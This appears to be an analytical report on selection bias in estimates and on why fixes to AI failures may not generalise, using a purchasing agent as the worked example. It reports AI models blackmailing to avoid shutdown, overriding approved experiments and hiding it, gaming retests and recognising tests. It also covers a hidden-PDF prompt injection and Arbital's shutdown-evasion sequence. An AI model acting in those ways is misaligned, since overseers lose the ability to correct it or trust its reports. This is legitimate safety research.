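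In the coin example, the nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves only 5 for real differences between the boxes. So w is 5/71.5 = 0.07, and the corrected estimate for the box marked 60 is 49.4. This is still too high but below 50, so the exact box now comes first.

For the purchasing project, the prior mean is the 70% base rate from comparable companies. Suppose both standard deviations are 1 in log-odds. Then about two-thirds of such projects have true chances between 46% and 86%. If a project's true chance is 85%, the lead's estimate will fall between 68% and 94% about two-thirds of the time. Because the variances are equal, w is 0.5, and the corrected estimate is 0.5 × 2.94 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 1.90, which is 87%. (Averaging over the remaining uncertainty in probabilities rather than log-odds gives 85%.) The later corrections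 still have to be made before the figure goes to the board.

The formula doesn't depend on how many agents the lead considered. With these standard deviations, the best-looking of three agents has, on average, an estimate 1.2 above the prior mean and a true value 0.6 above it. For the best-looking of ten, the figures are 2.2 and 1.1, so halving the estimate's distance from the prior mean is right in both cases.

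Picking the plan with the highest corrected estimate doesn't bring the bias back, provided the assumed prior and noise are right. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that it should, because the corrected figures are also estimates. But a corrected estimate is right on average across all the plans that could have received it, even when someone picks the highest, whereas an unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated estimates of the same plan.

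Correcting the estimates doesn't always change which plan is chosen. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, shrinkage keeps them in the same order. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* points out that the curse is expecting too much from a choice, which may still be a good one.

### When the prior or the noise is wrong

The lead has no measurements behind either standard deviation, and her answer depends on their ratio.

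| Noise standard deviation, if the prior's is 1 | w | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 93% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 87% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 78% |

If she assumes that projects differ twice as much as they really do, she will use a w of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5, and 60% of the curse will remain. The prior mean is also uncertain. The confidence interval for the base rate ran from 46% to 88%, and with w at 0.5, its two ends give corrected estimates of 80% and 92%.

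Shrinkage also assumes that the original estimate was noisy but unbiased. If the lead's estimates are too high by 1 in log-odds on average, she should subtract 1 before applying the formula, which lowers the result from 87% to 80%.

Ben-Haim objects that decision makers often have no source for the prior. He suggests asking instead how large the error in an estimate could be before the option's true value fell below some minimum acceptable value. For a single option, this is the estimate minus the minimum, divided by the size of a typical error. If someone needs at least 40 coins, the label on the box marked 60 could be too high by 2.4 typical errors before the box held too few, while the exact box is certain to hold enough. If she needs 55, the exact box is useless and the box marked 60 is worth a try. The method still requires the size of the errors, and it doesn't give the board a probability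 of success.

### Measuring the curse

Hu and Tang measured the curse in AI systems that improve themselves by trial. In each round, a language model from the Qwen family wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a fixed set of tasks. The researchers also tested the instructions on 600 tasks not used for selection. After the last round, the score on the selection tasks was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when there were 16 selection tasks, and 1 to 5 points too high when there were 256.

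Shrinkage worked well on single rounds. With 16 tasks, the measured advantage of the best new version over its rivals was 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinking it cut that average error to 0.6 points. But stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't reliably produce better instructions by the end of a run than keeping whichever version scored higher. The most dependable way to measure the improvement was to test the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh tasks. This removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

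Fresh data help only if they show what actually happens under the chosen plan. Many organisations use a model to predict how each patient, customer or refugee would fare under each option, choose the options with the best predictions, and report the predicted gain. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two used a model to predict the gain.

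Papers defending this method gave up to four reasons: the model was accurate, the data came from random assignment, the model was flexible enough to fit the truth, and the analysts used one sample to choose and another to evaluate. Bastani and colleagues show that the curse can remain even if all four are true. Two models trained on separate samples can make the same mistake, for example because both pull their predictions toward zero where data are scarce. The analyst then picks decisions that the first model overrates, and the second overrates them too.

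In a simulation designed to show how large the effect could be, no method of assigning refugees to cities could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The standard method still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee assignment had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove that the published gains are false, and one of the research teams has since confirmed gains with a method that doesn't rely on predictions. That method takes data from random assignment and counts only the people whose assignment matched what the new policy would have chosen. There are often few such people, so the result is noisy.

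The lead has a similar problem if she asks a colleague to rate the chosen agent again. The colleague's estimate isn't affected by the lead's random errors, but if both of them wrongly assume that suppliers' messages are harmless, both estimates will be too high.

### Matching the correction to the aim

A board may want to know how well the chosen agent will do, or only whether it is the best one available, and these aims can call for different corrections. Suppose the lead gives her chosen agent a 90% chance of success when its true chance is 80%, and the best agent, which she rejected, has a true chance of 85%. Her estimate is 10 points above the chosen agent's true chance and 5 points above the best agent's. The 5-point difference between the two true chances is her regret, the chance of success she lost by choosing the wrong agent.

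In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated experiments that compare options and tested several corrections against these aims. In cross-fitting, an analyst chooses an option with one part of the data, estimates its value with another, then swaps the parts and averages the estimates. In a bootstrap correction, she resamples her data many times to estimate how much selection inflates the result, then subtracts that amount.

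| True difference between options | Predicting how the chosen option will do | Estimating the value of the best option | Picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Doesn't matter |
| Small or moderate | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| Large | No correction | No correction | No correction |

These recommendations are for reducing average bias. Removing bias usually makes an estimate noisier, and Berman and colleagues warn that a company comparing a new option with a well-tested old one may then be unable to tell whether switching is worthwhile. Splitting the data also leaves less of it for making the choice. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, avoid splitting by calculating the bias and subtracting it, but they need an explicit formula for how the data led to the decision.

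The purchasing board wants to know how the chosen agent will do, so cross-fitting would be a suitable method if the lead had experimental data on all the agents. She has only her own judgements, so she has to use shrinkage with rough guesses about the noise.

### Several groups that could each launch

Selection can also happen across organisations. Suppose five laboratories are each able to release the same hazardous system, and each will do so if it estimates that the benefits outweigh the harm. The laboratory that releases it will tend to be the one with the most optimistic estimate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises even if every laboratory cares only about the common good and has unbiased estimates.

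In their model, the release has a true value of −1, and each group's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A single group wrongly judges the release to be good 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group does so is about 50% with four groups and 58% with five. Thomas Austin made this kind of mistake in 1859, when he imported European rabbits to Australia expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits, and only one of them had to think it was a good idea for it to happen.

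Shrinkage alone doesn't solve this. If the average release has a value of 0, moving a positive estimate toward 0 leaves it positive, so the group still goes ahead. The group also has to consider that its decision makes a difference only if all the others have judged the release to be harmful, which is evidence that it is. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each group should be if true values also vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A group on its own should act on any estimate above 0. With two groups the threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. To use these thresholds, each group has to know roughly how many others there are and assume that they follow the same rule.

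Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that groups share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, and they propose a general "principle of conformity", under which a group becomes less willing to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the principle, noting that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history doesn't clearly support it. The model probably also overstates the danger when all the groups read the same research, because adding more groups doesn't make a shared error more likely to cause a release.

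The curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a project. If each member of the purchasing company's board had a veto, the most pessimistic member would decide, and the board would reject too many good projects.

### An AI that searches for the best plan

An AI that chooses its own actions may compare far more options than a person can. Suppose it rates a million plans, and both the plans' true values and its rating errors have a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated plan will have a rating about 6.9 above average and a true value about 3.4 above average. The AI badly overestimates the plan, but the plan is still excellent. *Goodhart's Curse* concedes this for errors of this sort.

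The result is much worse if the AI is most unsure about the bad plans. In Yudkowsky's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the AI's estimates for them are typically off by $2. Another five lose $20 each, and the estimates for those are typically off by $100. An AI that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about 90% of the time.

Yudkowsky's main worry is an error in what the AI has learned to value. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which rewarded long programs rather than good ones. Goodhart's curse combines this law with the optimizer's curse. An AI that searches for the plan that scores highest on its learned values will tend to find one whose score is far above its actual value to people.

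Such plans are likely to be extreme, a problem Yudkowsky calls edge instantiation. Suppose the purchasing agent has learned from past orders that a low price per unit is good. All those orders were of ordinary size, so it never learned that storage matters. It may then give its highest rating to an order for forty years' supply of cardboard boxes, because that order has the lowest price per unit.

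More information corrects random error but may not correct this problem. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers define human values as whatever human brains want most. While the AI knows little about brains, it listens to people's warnings because they are evidence about those values. Once it understands brains completely, it concludes that it should give everyone heroin and no longer has a reason to listen. Shrinkage has a similar weakness. If the prior or the noise estimate is badly wrong for some plans, a wide enough search will probably find those plans.

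Yudkowsky mentions two remedies. In mild optimization, the AI looks for a good plan without pushing for the very best. Conservative strategies keep it close to plans that people have already approved. A simple form of mild optimization is to pick a plan at random from the top tenth of the million. With the ordinary random errors above, this would cut the average overestimate from 3.4 to 1.2, but it would lower the chosen plan's true value by just as much. It therefore isn't worth doing unless the highest-rated plans are likely to be wrong in some worse way. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* adds that mild optimization weakens the bias but doesn't remove it. Yudkowsky expects the AI's search to find any loophole in the definition of "mild" or "conservative".

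Most of this is still theory. Yudkowsky writes that nobody has yet convincingly worked out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. Hu and Tang's experiments studied noisy test scores, not mislearned values, and even there the evidence of real harm is weak. Their model predicts that if every proposed change is slightly harmful, a program that tests each round on fresh tasks will get steadily worse while reporting a gain each time it accepts a change. They saw performance fall in exploratory runs, which reused the same tasks, but not in the runs they had registered in advance.

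Conservative methods are better developed for ordinary decisions. Bastani and colleagues cite work on algorithms that limit how far a new policy can depart from the old one, or that choose by a cautious lower estimate of the gain instead of the average. The purchasing company could do something similar by restricting the agent to suppliers and order sizes from the past year. The company would miss some real bargains, but the agent could no longer order a forty-year supply of boxes.

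## What a fixed failure says about the failures that remain

Before the launch, the lead's team tests the agent on invented suppliers. One of them sends a PDF invoice with white text on a white background telling the agent to double its next order, and the agent does so. The team adds a filter that removes hidden text from PDF files and repeats the test, and the agent orders the right amount. The lead tells the board that she has fixed a failure, so the project must now have a better chance than the 95% she gave it earlier.

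This is patch-based reasoning, in which someone finds a failure, repairs it, sees the test pass and raises the estimate. The filter certainly makes the agent safer. But the lead chose 95% before the trials, when she thought there was only a 1% chance that an outsider would take control of the agent through a message. She has raised her estimate because of the repair without first lowering it because of the failure.

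### The discovery as evidence

Suppose the agent's maker trained it either thoroughly or poorly for dealing with outsiders, and the lead thinks thorough training is 80% likely. The chance that at least one of the other four failures on her list happens is 1% after thorough training and 16% after poor training. The weighted average is 4%, which matches her estimate of 1% for each failure.

Suppose also that trials like the team's reveal a failure 10% of the time after thorough training and 60% of the time after poor training. After the team finds one, the probability of poor training rises from 20% to 60%, and the chance of at least one of the other four failures rises to 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 16% = 10%. Even if the filter removes the observed failure completely, the lead's estimate should fall from 95% to 90%.

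The estimate can also rise. If such failures were equally common after thorough and poor training, the lead would learn nothing about the other four from discovering this one, and a perfect repair would raise her estimate from 95% to 96%. It can't rise further, because she gave this failure only a 1% chance to begin with.

### Why problems return after a fix

Yudkowsky calls a problem patch-resistant if simple fixes only make it return in another form. Arbital's *Patch resistance* adds that such a problem may still have a solution that isn't simple, and traces most alleged cases to two sources.

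Sometimes a fix blocks only one way of reaching the AI's goal and leaves the goal itself unchanged. Arbital's example is an AI that can rewrite its own code and that its programmers want to be able to shut down.

| What the programmers do | What the AI does next |
|---|---|
| Write a shutdown function | Deletes the function, because it can achieve more if it keeps running |
| Add a penalty for deleting or blocking the function | Writes a new function that restarts it after the shutdown |
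| Add a penalty for running after a shutdown | Builds a second program that pursues the same goal while the AI itself is off |

Each penalty covers what the programmers have just seen, and the AI's next-best plan, called the nearest unblocked strategy, is nearly the same as the one they blocked.

Something similar happened in a naval wargame around 1982. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had found that damaged warships could swap places with undamaged ones held back as fuel tenders. The organisers changed the rules to slow the swap down. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One of them favoured fleets that sank their own damaged ships to avoid being slowed down.

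In other cases the goal people have in mind is too complex for a short list of exclusions. Arbital imagines programmers who want an AI to make people happy and ask it to maximise smiling. The AI proposes pinning people's lips into a smile. The programmers redefine the goal as the brain states that usually produce smiles, and the AI proposes heroin. When they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetic changes that make the brain produce its own opiates. When they explain that happiness should come from real events, it proposes putting everyone in a simulated world. The best plan under each simple definition is very different from what the programmers meant, so each new exclusion leads the AI to another strange, extreme plan.

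Both examples assume an AI that searches for whatever scores highest on an explicit goal, with prohibitions added as penalties. Competent developers may never build such a system, and today's language models learn mostly from examples and feedback. The argument is also weak where people can check every alternative. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre leaves eight squares, and a player can check that none of them gives the same advantage.

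The fraudsters who write to the purchasing agent have such a goal, though as far as we know the agent does not. Once hidden text in PDF files stops working, they will try text in an email signature or a scanned delivery note. The lead therefore has to worry about nearby unblocked strategies even if the agent never looks for one.

### Learning the general rule

A system might instead learn a general lesson from its patches. If the team corrects the agent for following instructions hidden in an invoice, then in an email signature, then in a delivery note, the agent may infer that it shouldn't take orders from suppliers at all.

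In the favourable case, which Arbital calls correlated coverage, a system that gets part of a subject right tends to get the rest right too. Mathematics is probably like this. An AI that could prove Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture on its own could probably also work out Gödel's theorem without having it programmed in as a special case. Arbital argues that human values are different because they contain many independent parts, so an AI can get one part right but not the others.

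A growing list of exceptions suggests that the purchasing team is using the wrong kind of fix. AI researchers had a similar problem before they had causal models. They tried to write logical rules for a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off, and they kept adding exceptions. A causal model handles the same case compactly by representing the burglar and the earthquake as two possible causes of one alarm.

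Corrections can also teach the wrong lesson. If the team corrects an agent only during trials, the agent might learn to ignore suppliers' orders in general, or only in trials. The examples alone may not determine which rule it learns. In a small demonstration by Anthropic, two models first trained on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, then on identical examples of those preferences. Each model then applied the values from its document to unrelated subjects such as art and transport. So the same corrections can produce different general rules, and developers have some influence over which one a model learns.

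### The value of a passed retest

The lead needs to know how likely it is that the filter fixed the underlying weakness. A general fix does this, while a local fix removes little more than the case the team saw. Suppose she considers the two equally likely before the retest and makes the guesses below, where "returns" means that the same weakness causes a serious incident within the year, by whatever route.

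| | General fix | Local fix |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the retest | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of passing the retest | 95% | 80% |
| Chance that the failure returns | 2% | 30% |
| Probability after a passed retest | 54% | 46% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. The probability that a fix is general and passes is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and the probability that it is local and passes is 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. A fix that passed is therefore general with probability 0.475/0.875 = 0.543. The chance that the failure returns is then 0.543 × 0.02 + 0.457 × 0.30 = 0.148, or 14.8%, whereas the lead had assumed 1%.

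Without the retest, the chance of return would have been 16%, so passing it lowered the chance by only about one percentage point. A local fix nearly always passes the retest too, because the team built it to handle exactly this case. Repeating the trial doesn't help much, because even if every repetition were independent, the agent would have to pass 20 times to bring the chance of return below 3%. The repetitions aren't independent, since a filter that catches one white sentence will catch it every time.

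The answer depends far more on the lead's other guesses. The chance of return would be 6.9% if she had initially thought a general fix 80% likely, and 24% if she had thought it 20% likely. But no retest could bring her estimate back to 1%, because she assumes that even a general fix fails 2% of the time.

If the risk from this failure is 14.8% instead of 1%, and the risk from each of the other four is still 1%, the chance of a year without a serious incident is 0.99⁴ × 0.852 = 0.82. If the discovery also raises the combined risk from the other four to 10%, as above, the chance is about 0.77.

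### Repairs to ordinary software

Software engineers have kept records of failed repairs for much longer than AI developers. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. The match with the 14.8% in this report's lead is a coincidence. Of the fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when processes running at once interfere with one another, 39% were incorrect. Developers who had never worked on the relevant file made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

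An operating system's developers can read the code they are repairing, but developers can't read a neural network to find out why the purchasing agent obeyed a stranger. These rates are therefore weaker evidence than they might seem that 50% is too pessimistic for a local fix.

Attackers look for what a repair has missed. Google's Project Zero studies zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Its *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) reports that a quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already made public. Stone (2022) estimated that better patches and tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days seen in the first six months of 2022. One flaw in Chromium, the software behind Google's browser, was a variant of flaws from 2016 and 2021, and its own first fix was incomplete.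 The Record's article on the whole of 2022 is titled *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*.

The lead can't use 40% as the chance that her fix will fail, because it is the share of attacks that resembled older ones, not the share of fixes that attackers got around. Suppose a company repaired 1,000 flaws, and attackers then exploited variants of four of them, along with six new flaws. Variants would make up 40% of the attacks, but only 0.4% of the repairs would have failed. The zero-day records are better evidence about where the next attack will come from than about whether a fix will hold, and they support testing close to the old failure.

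### Fixes that passed the test and failed elsewhere

Anthropic faced the lead's problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of removing this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4. It measured how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

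| Additional training data | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | About 1% |

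The last two fixes did equally well on these scenarios. The researchers then ran a broader automated audit covering situations unlike those in the training data. Training on scenarios similar to the original test didn't improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice got the best overall score for misbehaviour. Had they only repeated the original test, the researchers couldn't have told the two fixes apart.

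Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had the same problem. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

Kutasov and colleagues also found fixes that transferred well. Training on documents about Claude's intended character, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, cut one blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. But Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, mostly the small and medium-sized ones, and the researchers don't fully understand why the methods work.

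Researchers can run a cleaner experiment when they create the failure themselves. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which earlier work had shown also makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to remove the harm with ordinary helpful and harmless chats, and asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" They also asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure code it was trained on.

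| Repair | Harmful answers, ordinary questions | Harmful answers, code format |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 good chats after the insecure code | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Good chats mixed in, with insecure code as 20% of the data | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |

On ordinary questions, both repairs look nearly perfect. In the code format, harmful answers are about fifty times as common after the mixed training as after the separate round of good chats. The separate round was close to a general fix, but it did not fully restore the behavior of the original GPT-4o, which gave no harmful answers in either format.

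The trigger can be innocent. Dubiński and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a harmful answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The researchers knew which cues to try because they had planted the flaw, but a purchasing team wouldn't have that advantage.

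Dubiński and colleagues also tested a method that Anthropic uses, in which the training prompts tell the model that the bad behaviour is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as malicious. They cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which the method greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour. In their own tests it worked on ordinary questions, but harmful answers could return when the prompt included the sentence used in training. With that sentence in the prompt, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own outputs, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also seen misbehaviour persist in some contexts after ordinary safety training.

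Later tests of Claude and its competitors found other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated jobs and searched for failures. In one simulation, an AI research agent objected to an experiment that its team had approved. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those.

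The blackmail fix hadn't covered every way of overriding people. But Lynch and colleagues chose the scenario because it produced failures, and they warn against ranking models by these rates. They also didn't run it on models from before the fix, so we can't tell whether the fix reduced this behaviour too.

### Fixes that transferred

The strongest evidence for optimism comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could fix ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small open-weight model to score better on three to five public tests at once. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

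Chen and colleagues checked for transfer in three ways. They hid one test per failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. They applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. They also ran simulated conversations of up to five turns, in which the repaired models did better on almost every failure and conversation length.

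The conversations are the check least affected by selection, because the researchers had used the hidden test to choose which of the leading methods to examine further. The scores on the public tests are too high because, as Chen and colleagues point out, each came from the best of about 150 attempts, and the top score among many attempts is usually partly luck.

Fixes optimised against a single test did not transfer. For attacks that trick a model into helping with something harmful, for example, the agents had to defend against a string of odd characters, a role-play and a reworded request together. A method that blocked only one scored zero overall, but the purchasing team built its filter against one trick.

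"Mitigate" also means less than "fix". When Chen and colleagues compared versions of their system on flattery, the best methods closed only about a quarter of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Researchers also already knew how to measure all ten failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in research where people can't easily check the results, automated work could look convincing and still contain serious errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues cite that argument and limit their claims to failures with good tests.

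The agents sometimes gamed the retest. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a better score through random variation. Human teams can do this without meaning to, by making small changes until a test passes.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent can also pass a retest because it recognises the test (evaluation awareness). This makes the retest even less informative, because a local fix will then pass nearly as often as a general one. If the local fix in the lead's example passed 95% of the time instead of 80%, the retest would leave her estimate of the chance of return unchanged at 16%.

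Reading what the model writes may not reveal this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a detector for each of six open-weight models, using the difference between the model's internal activity when it was told it was talking to a real user and when it was told it was talking to an AI evaluator. Given a test question and a message from a real conversation, the detector correctly identified which was which more than 70% of the time in every model, at the network layer where it worked best. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

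A second AI then read the models' answers to 1,000 test questions and looked for signs that the models knew they were being tested. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The detector's readings barely predicted which answers would contain such signs. So if an agent doesn't mention being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. The detector is imperfect too, since it may partly respond to differences in subject and style between test questions and ordinary conversations.

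Counts of such remarks also depend on the rules for counting. Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower score when in doubt, while *Value Leakage* (2026) counts even a hedged remark that something might be a test. The lead can't compare two models' rates if researchers measured them differently.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In 12 of 20 runs by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, the difference between the two groups means little.

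A model may behave differently in a test than in real use because its training didn't generalise, or because it pursues another aim when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that both causes can produce the same test results. The purchasing team can make its trials more realistic, for instance by mixing them with real orders that an employee reviews before they go out. The team needs a separate correction for failures that occur only in settings it can't reproduce.

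### Checking the filter

The most useful next step is to test cases that are close to the original failure but weren't used in the repair. Someone outside the team could put the same instruction in visible text, in an email signature, in a scanned delivery note and in another language. Suppose a general fix would pass all of these cases 90% of the time and a local fix only 30% of the time. If the agent passes them all, the chance that the failure returns falls from 14.8% to 8.1%. If it fails any of them, the chance rises to 26%. If the team then adjusts the filter to pass these cases, it needs new ones for the next test.

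The team should also find out why the agent obeyed. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Claude's safety training had rewarded bad behaviour, other training had caused it, or the safety training had left a gap. They concluded that a gap was largely responsible, since nearly all of that training had used ordinary chats and the failures appeared when the model acted on its own with tools. Adding tools to the training scenarios helped, even though the model never needed to use the tools.

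The purchasing agent may have obeyed because its PDF reader passed on text that no person would see, or because it gives a supplier's words the same authority as the company's. If the agent doubles its order in the visible-text trial, where the instruction is in plain sight, the second explanation is the right one and the filter hasn't fixed the cause. The company might then do better to limit order size in the ordering system, which would cap this loss whatever the agent reads.

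After each repair, the team also needs to rerun its trials for the other four failures, because a fix for one problem can make another worse. When Chen and colleagues had an AI repair ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten.

The lead should report how many fixes the team tried, including the ones that didn't work. A useless fix that passes a noisy test 20% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Earlier failures make the next fix less promising. If two fixes for the hidden instructions have already turned out to be local, a simple rule for updating from a 50% starting point gives the third a 25% chance of being general. If the third fix then passes a retest, there is still a 22% chance that the failure will return. The lead could reasonably be more hopeful if the third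 fix addresses a cause that the first two missed.

Even a good record loses value when the agent's maker replaces the underlying model. Arbital predicts that anything developers had to patch until it worked will probably break in a much more capable system. The company should therefore keep its neighbouring cases secret from the repair team and rerun them on any new model before it places orders.

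## Allowing for failures that appear only late

Suppose the purchasing agent has handled 9,000 invented orders since its last repair without a serious incident. The company places about 9,000 orders a year, so the lead tells the board that the agent has in effect already worked for a year without trouble.

She may still have missed a late-appearing failure, one that can't or is very unlikely to appear in the tests. Some failures are too rare to turn up in 9,000 orders. Others need something the trials lack, such as a supplier who spends months winning the agent's trust. More trials of the same kind will eventually reveal a rare failure, but not one that depends on a missing condition.

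### What 9,000 clean orders prove

Assume first that real orders are just like the invented ones. Each has the same unknown chance q of causing a serious incident, and the orders are independent. The lead starts with a uniform prior, which treats all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of n clean orders in a row is then the average of (1 − q)ⁿ over those values, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m clean orders is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next m orders are clean if the first n were:

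(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

| Orders after 9,000 clean ones | Time they take | Chance that all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under an hour | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | Six weeks | 90% |
| 9,000 | One year | 50% |
| 90,000 | Ten years | 9% |

So after a clean year of trials, the team can claim only an even chance of a second clean year. To reach 95% this way, it would need about 171,000 clean orders, or nineteen years' worth.

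The rule of three supports similar caution without requiring a prior. If the chance of a serious incident were 3/n per order, n orders in a row would pass without one only about 5% of the time. So after n orders without an incident, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance is below 3/n. Here that limit is 1 in 3,000, and a chance that high would still mean an average of three serious incidents a year.

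The lead can fairly object that a uniform prior is too pessimistic, since nobody expects a finished product to fail on half its orders. She could instead start from the 70% base rate for comparable companies. In the formula, starting there is like having already seen about 21,000 clean orders, because 21,000/30,000 = 0.70. Adding the team's 9,000 clean orders raises the chance of a clean year to 30,000/39,000, or 77%. Other priors with the same base rate give somewhat different answers.

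Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much testing can prove about safety-critical software. In their version of the formula, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. An often-quoted requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Someone with no other evidence would have to see a system run without failing for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that such requirements had prompted their 1993 paper.

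Finding and repairing faults improves a program less and less as testing continues. In one data set from a command and control system, almost twelve times as much testing made the average time to the next failure less than four times as long. Engineers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

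A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident in a repair except through a long run without failures afterwards, so the lead should count only the orders since the last repair. They add that a program's reliability is always relative to its environment. An operating system that is reliable at one site can be unreliable at another, and engineers had no method for predicting its reliability at one site from its record at another.

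Evidence from elsewhere can make up for a lack of testing only if it is very strong. Even if a development method has produced a reliable system five times out of five, a uniform prior gives it only a 6/7 (86%) chance of success next time, assuming the next system resembles the earlier ones.

### When real use differs from the trials

The formula no longer applies if the real orders differ from the trials in a way that matters. In Arbital's *Context disaster*, Yudkowsky compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. We can use the balls drawn so far to make statistical predictions about later draws from the same barrel. We may also learn something about a similar barrel, but without a guarantee.

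Yudkowsky accepts induction in general. Physicists who measured the mass of the electron before 2017 reasonably expected the same mass afterwards. But he thinks there are specific reasons to expect an AI's good behaviour to break down when the system becomes more capable or gains new powers. He calls this change from beneficial to harmful a context change, and describes three ways it can happen.

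Some failures appear only late because the AI gains a wider choice of actions. It may choose well among the few actions open to it during development and badly among the many it has later, without any change in how it chooses. Suppose a purchasing agent is tested in trials where it picks from forty invented suppliers, all of them legitimate. In real use it can buy from anyone on the internet, and the cheapest seller may be offering stolen goods. An agent that always takes the lowest price would pass the trials and then buy the stolen goods.

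Another late failure is what Bostrom called a treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI whose aims differ from its developers' may realise that they would retrain it if they knew, and so behave as they wish until they can no longer stop it. In Yudkowsky's version of the smile-maximising AI, the programmers have already changed its goal once because it tickled people. When it later thinks of using heroin to make people smile, it has learned from that change to expect another, so it gives nobody heroin and is as reassuring as possible while the programmers are still in charge.

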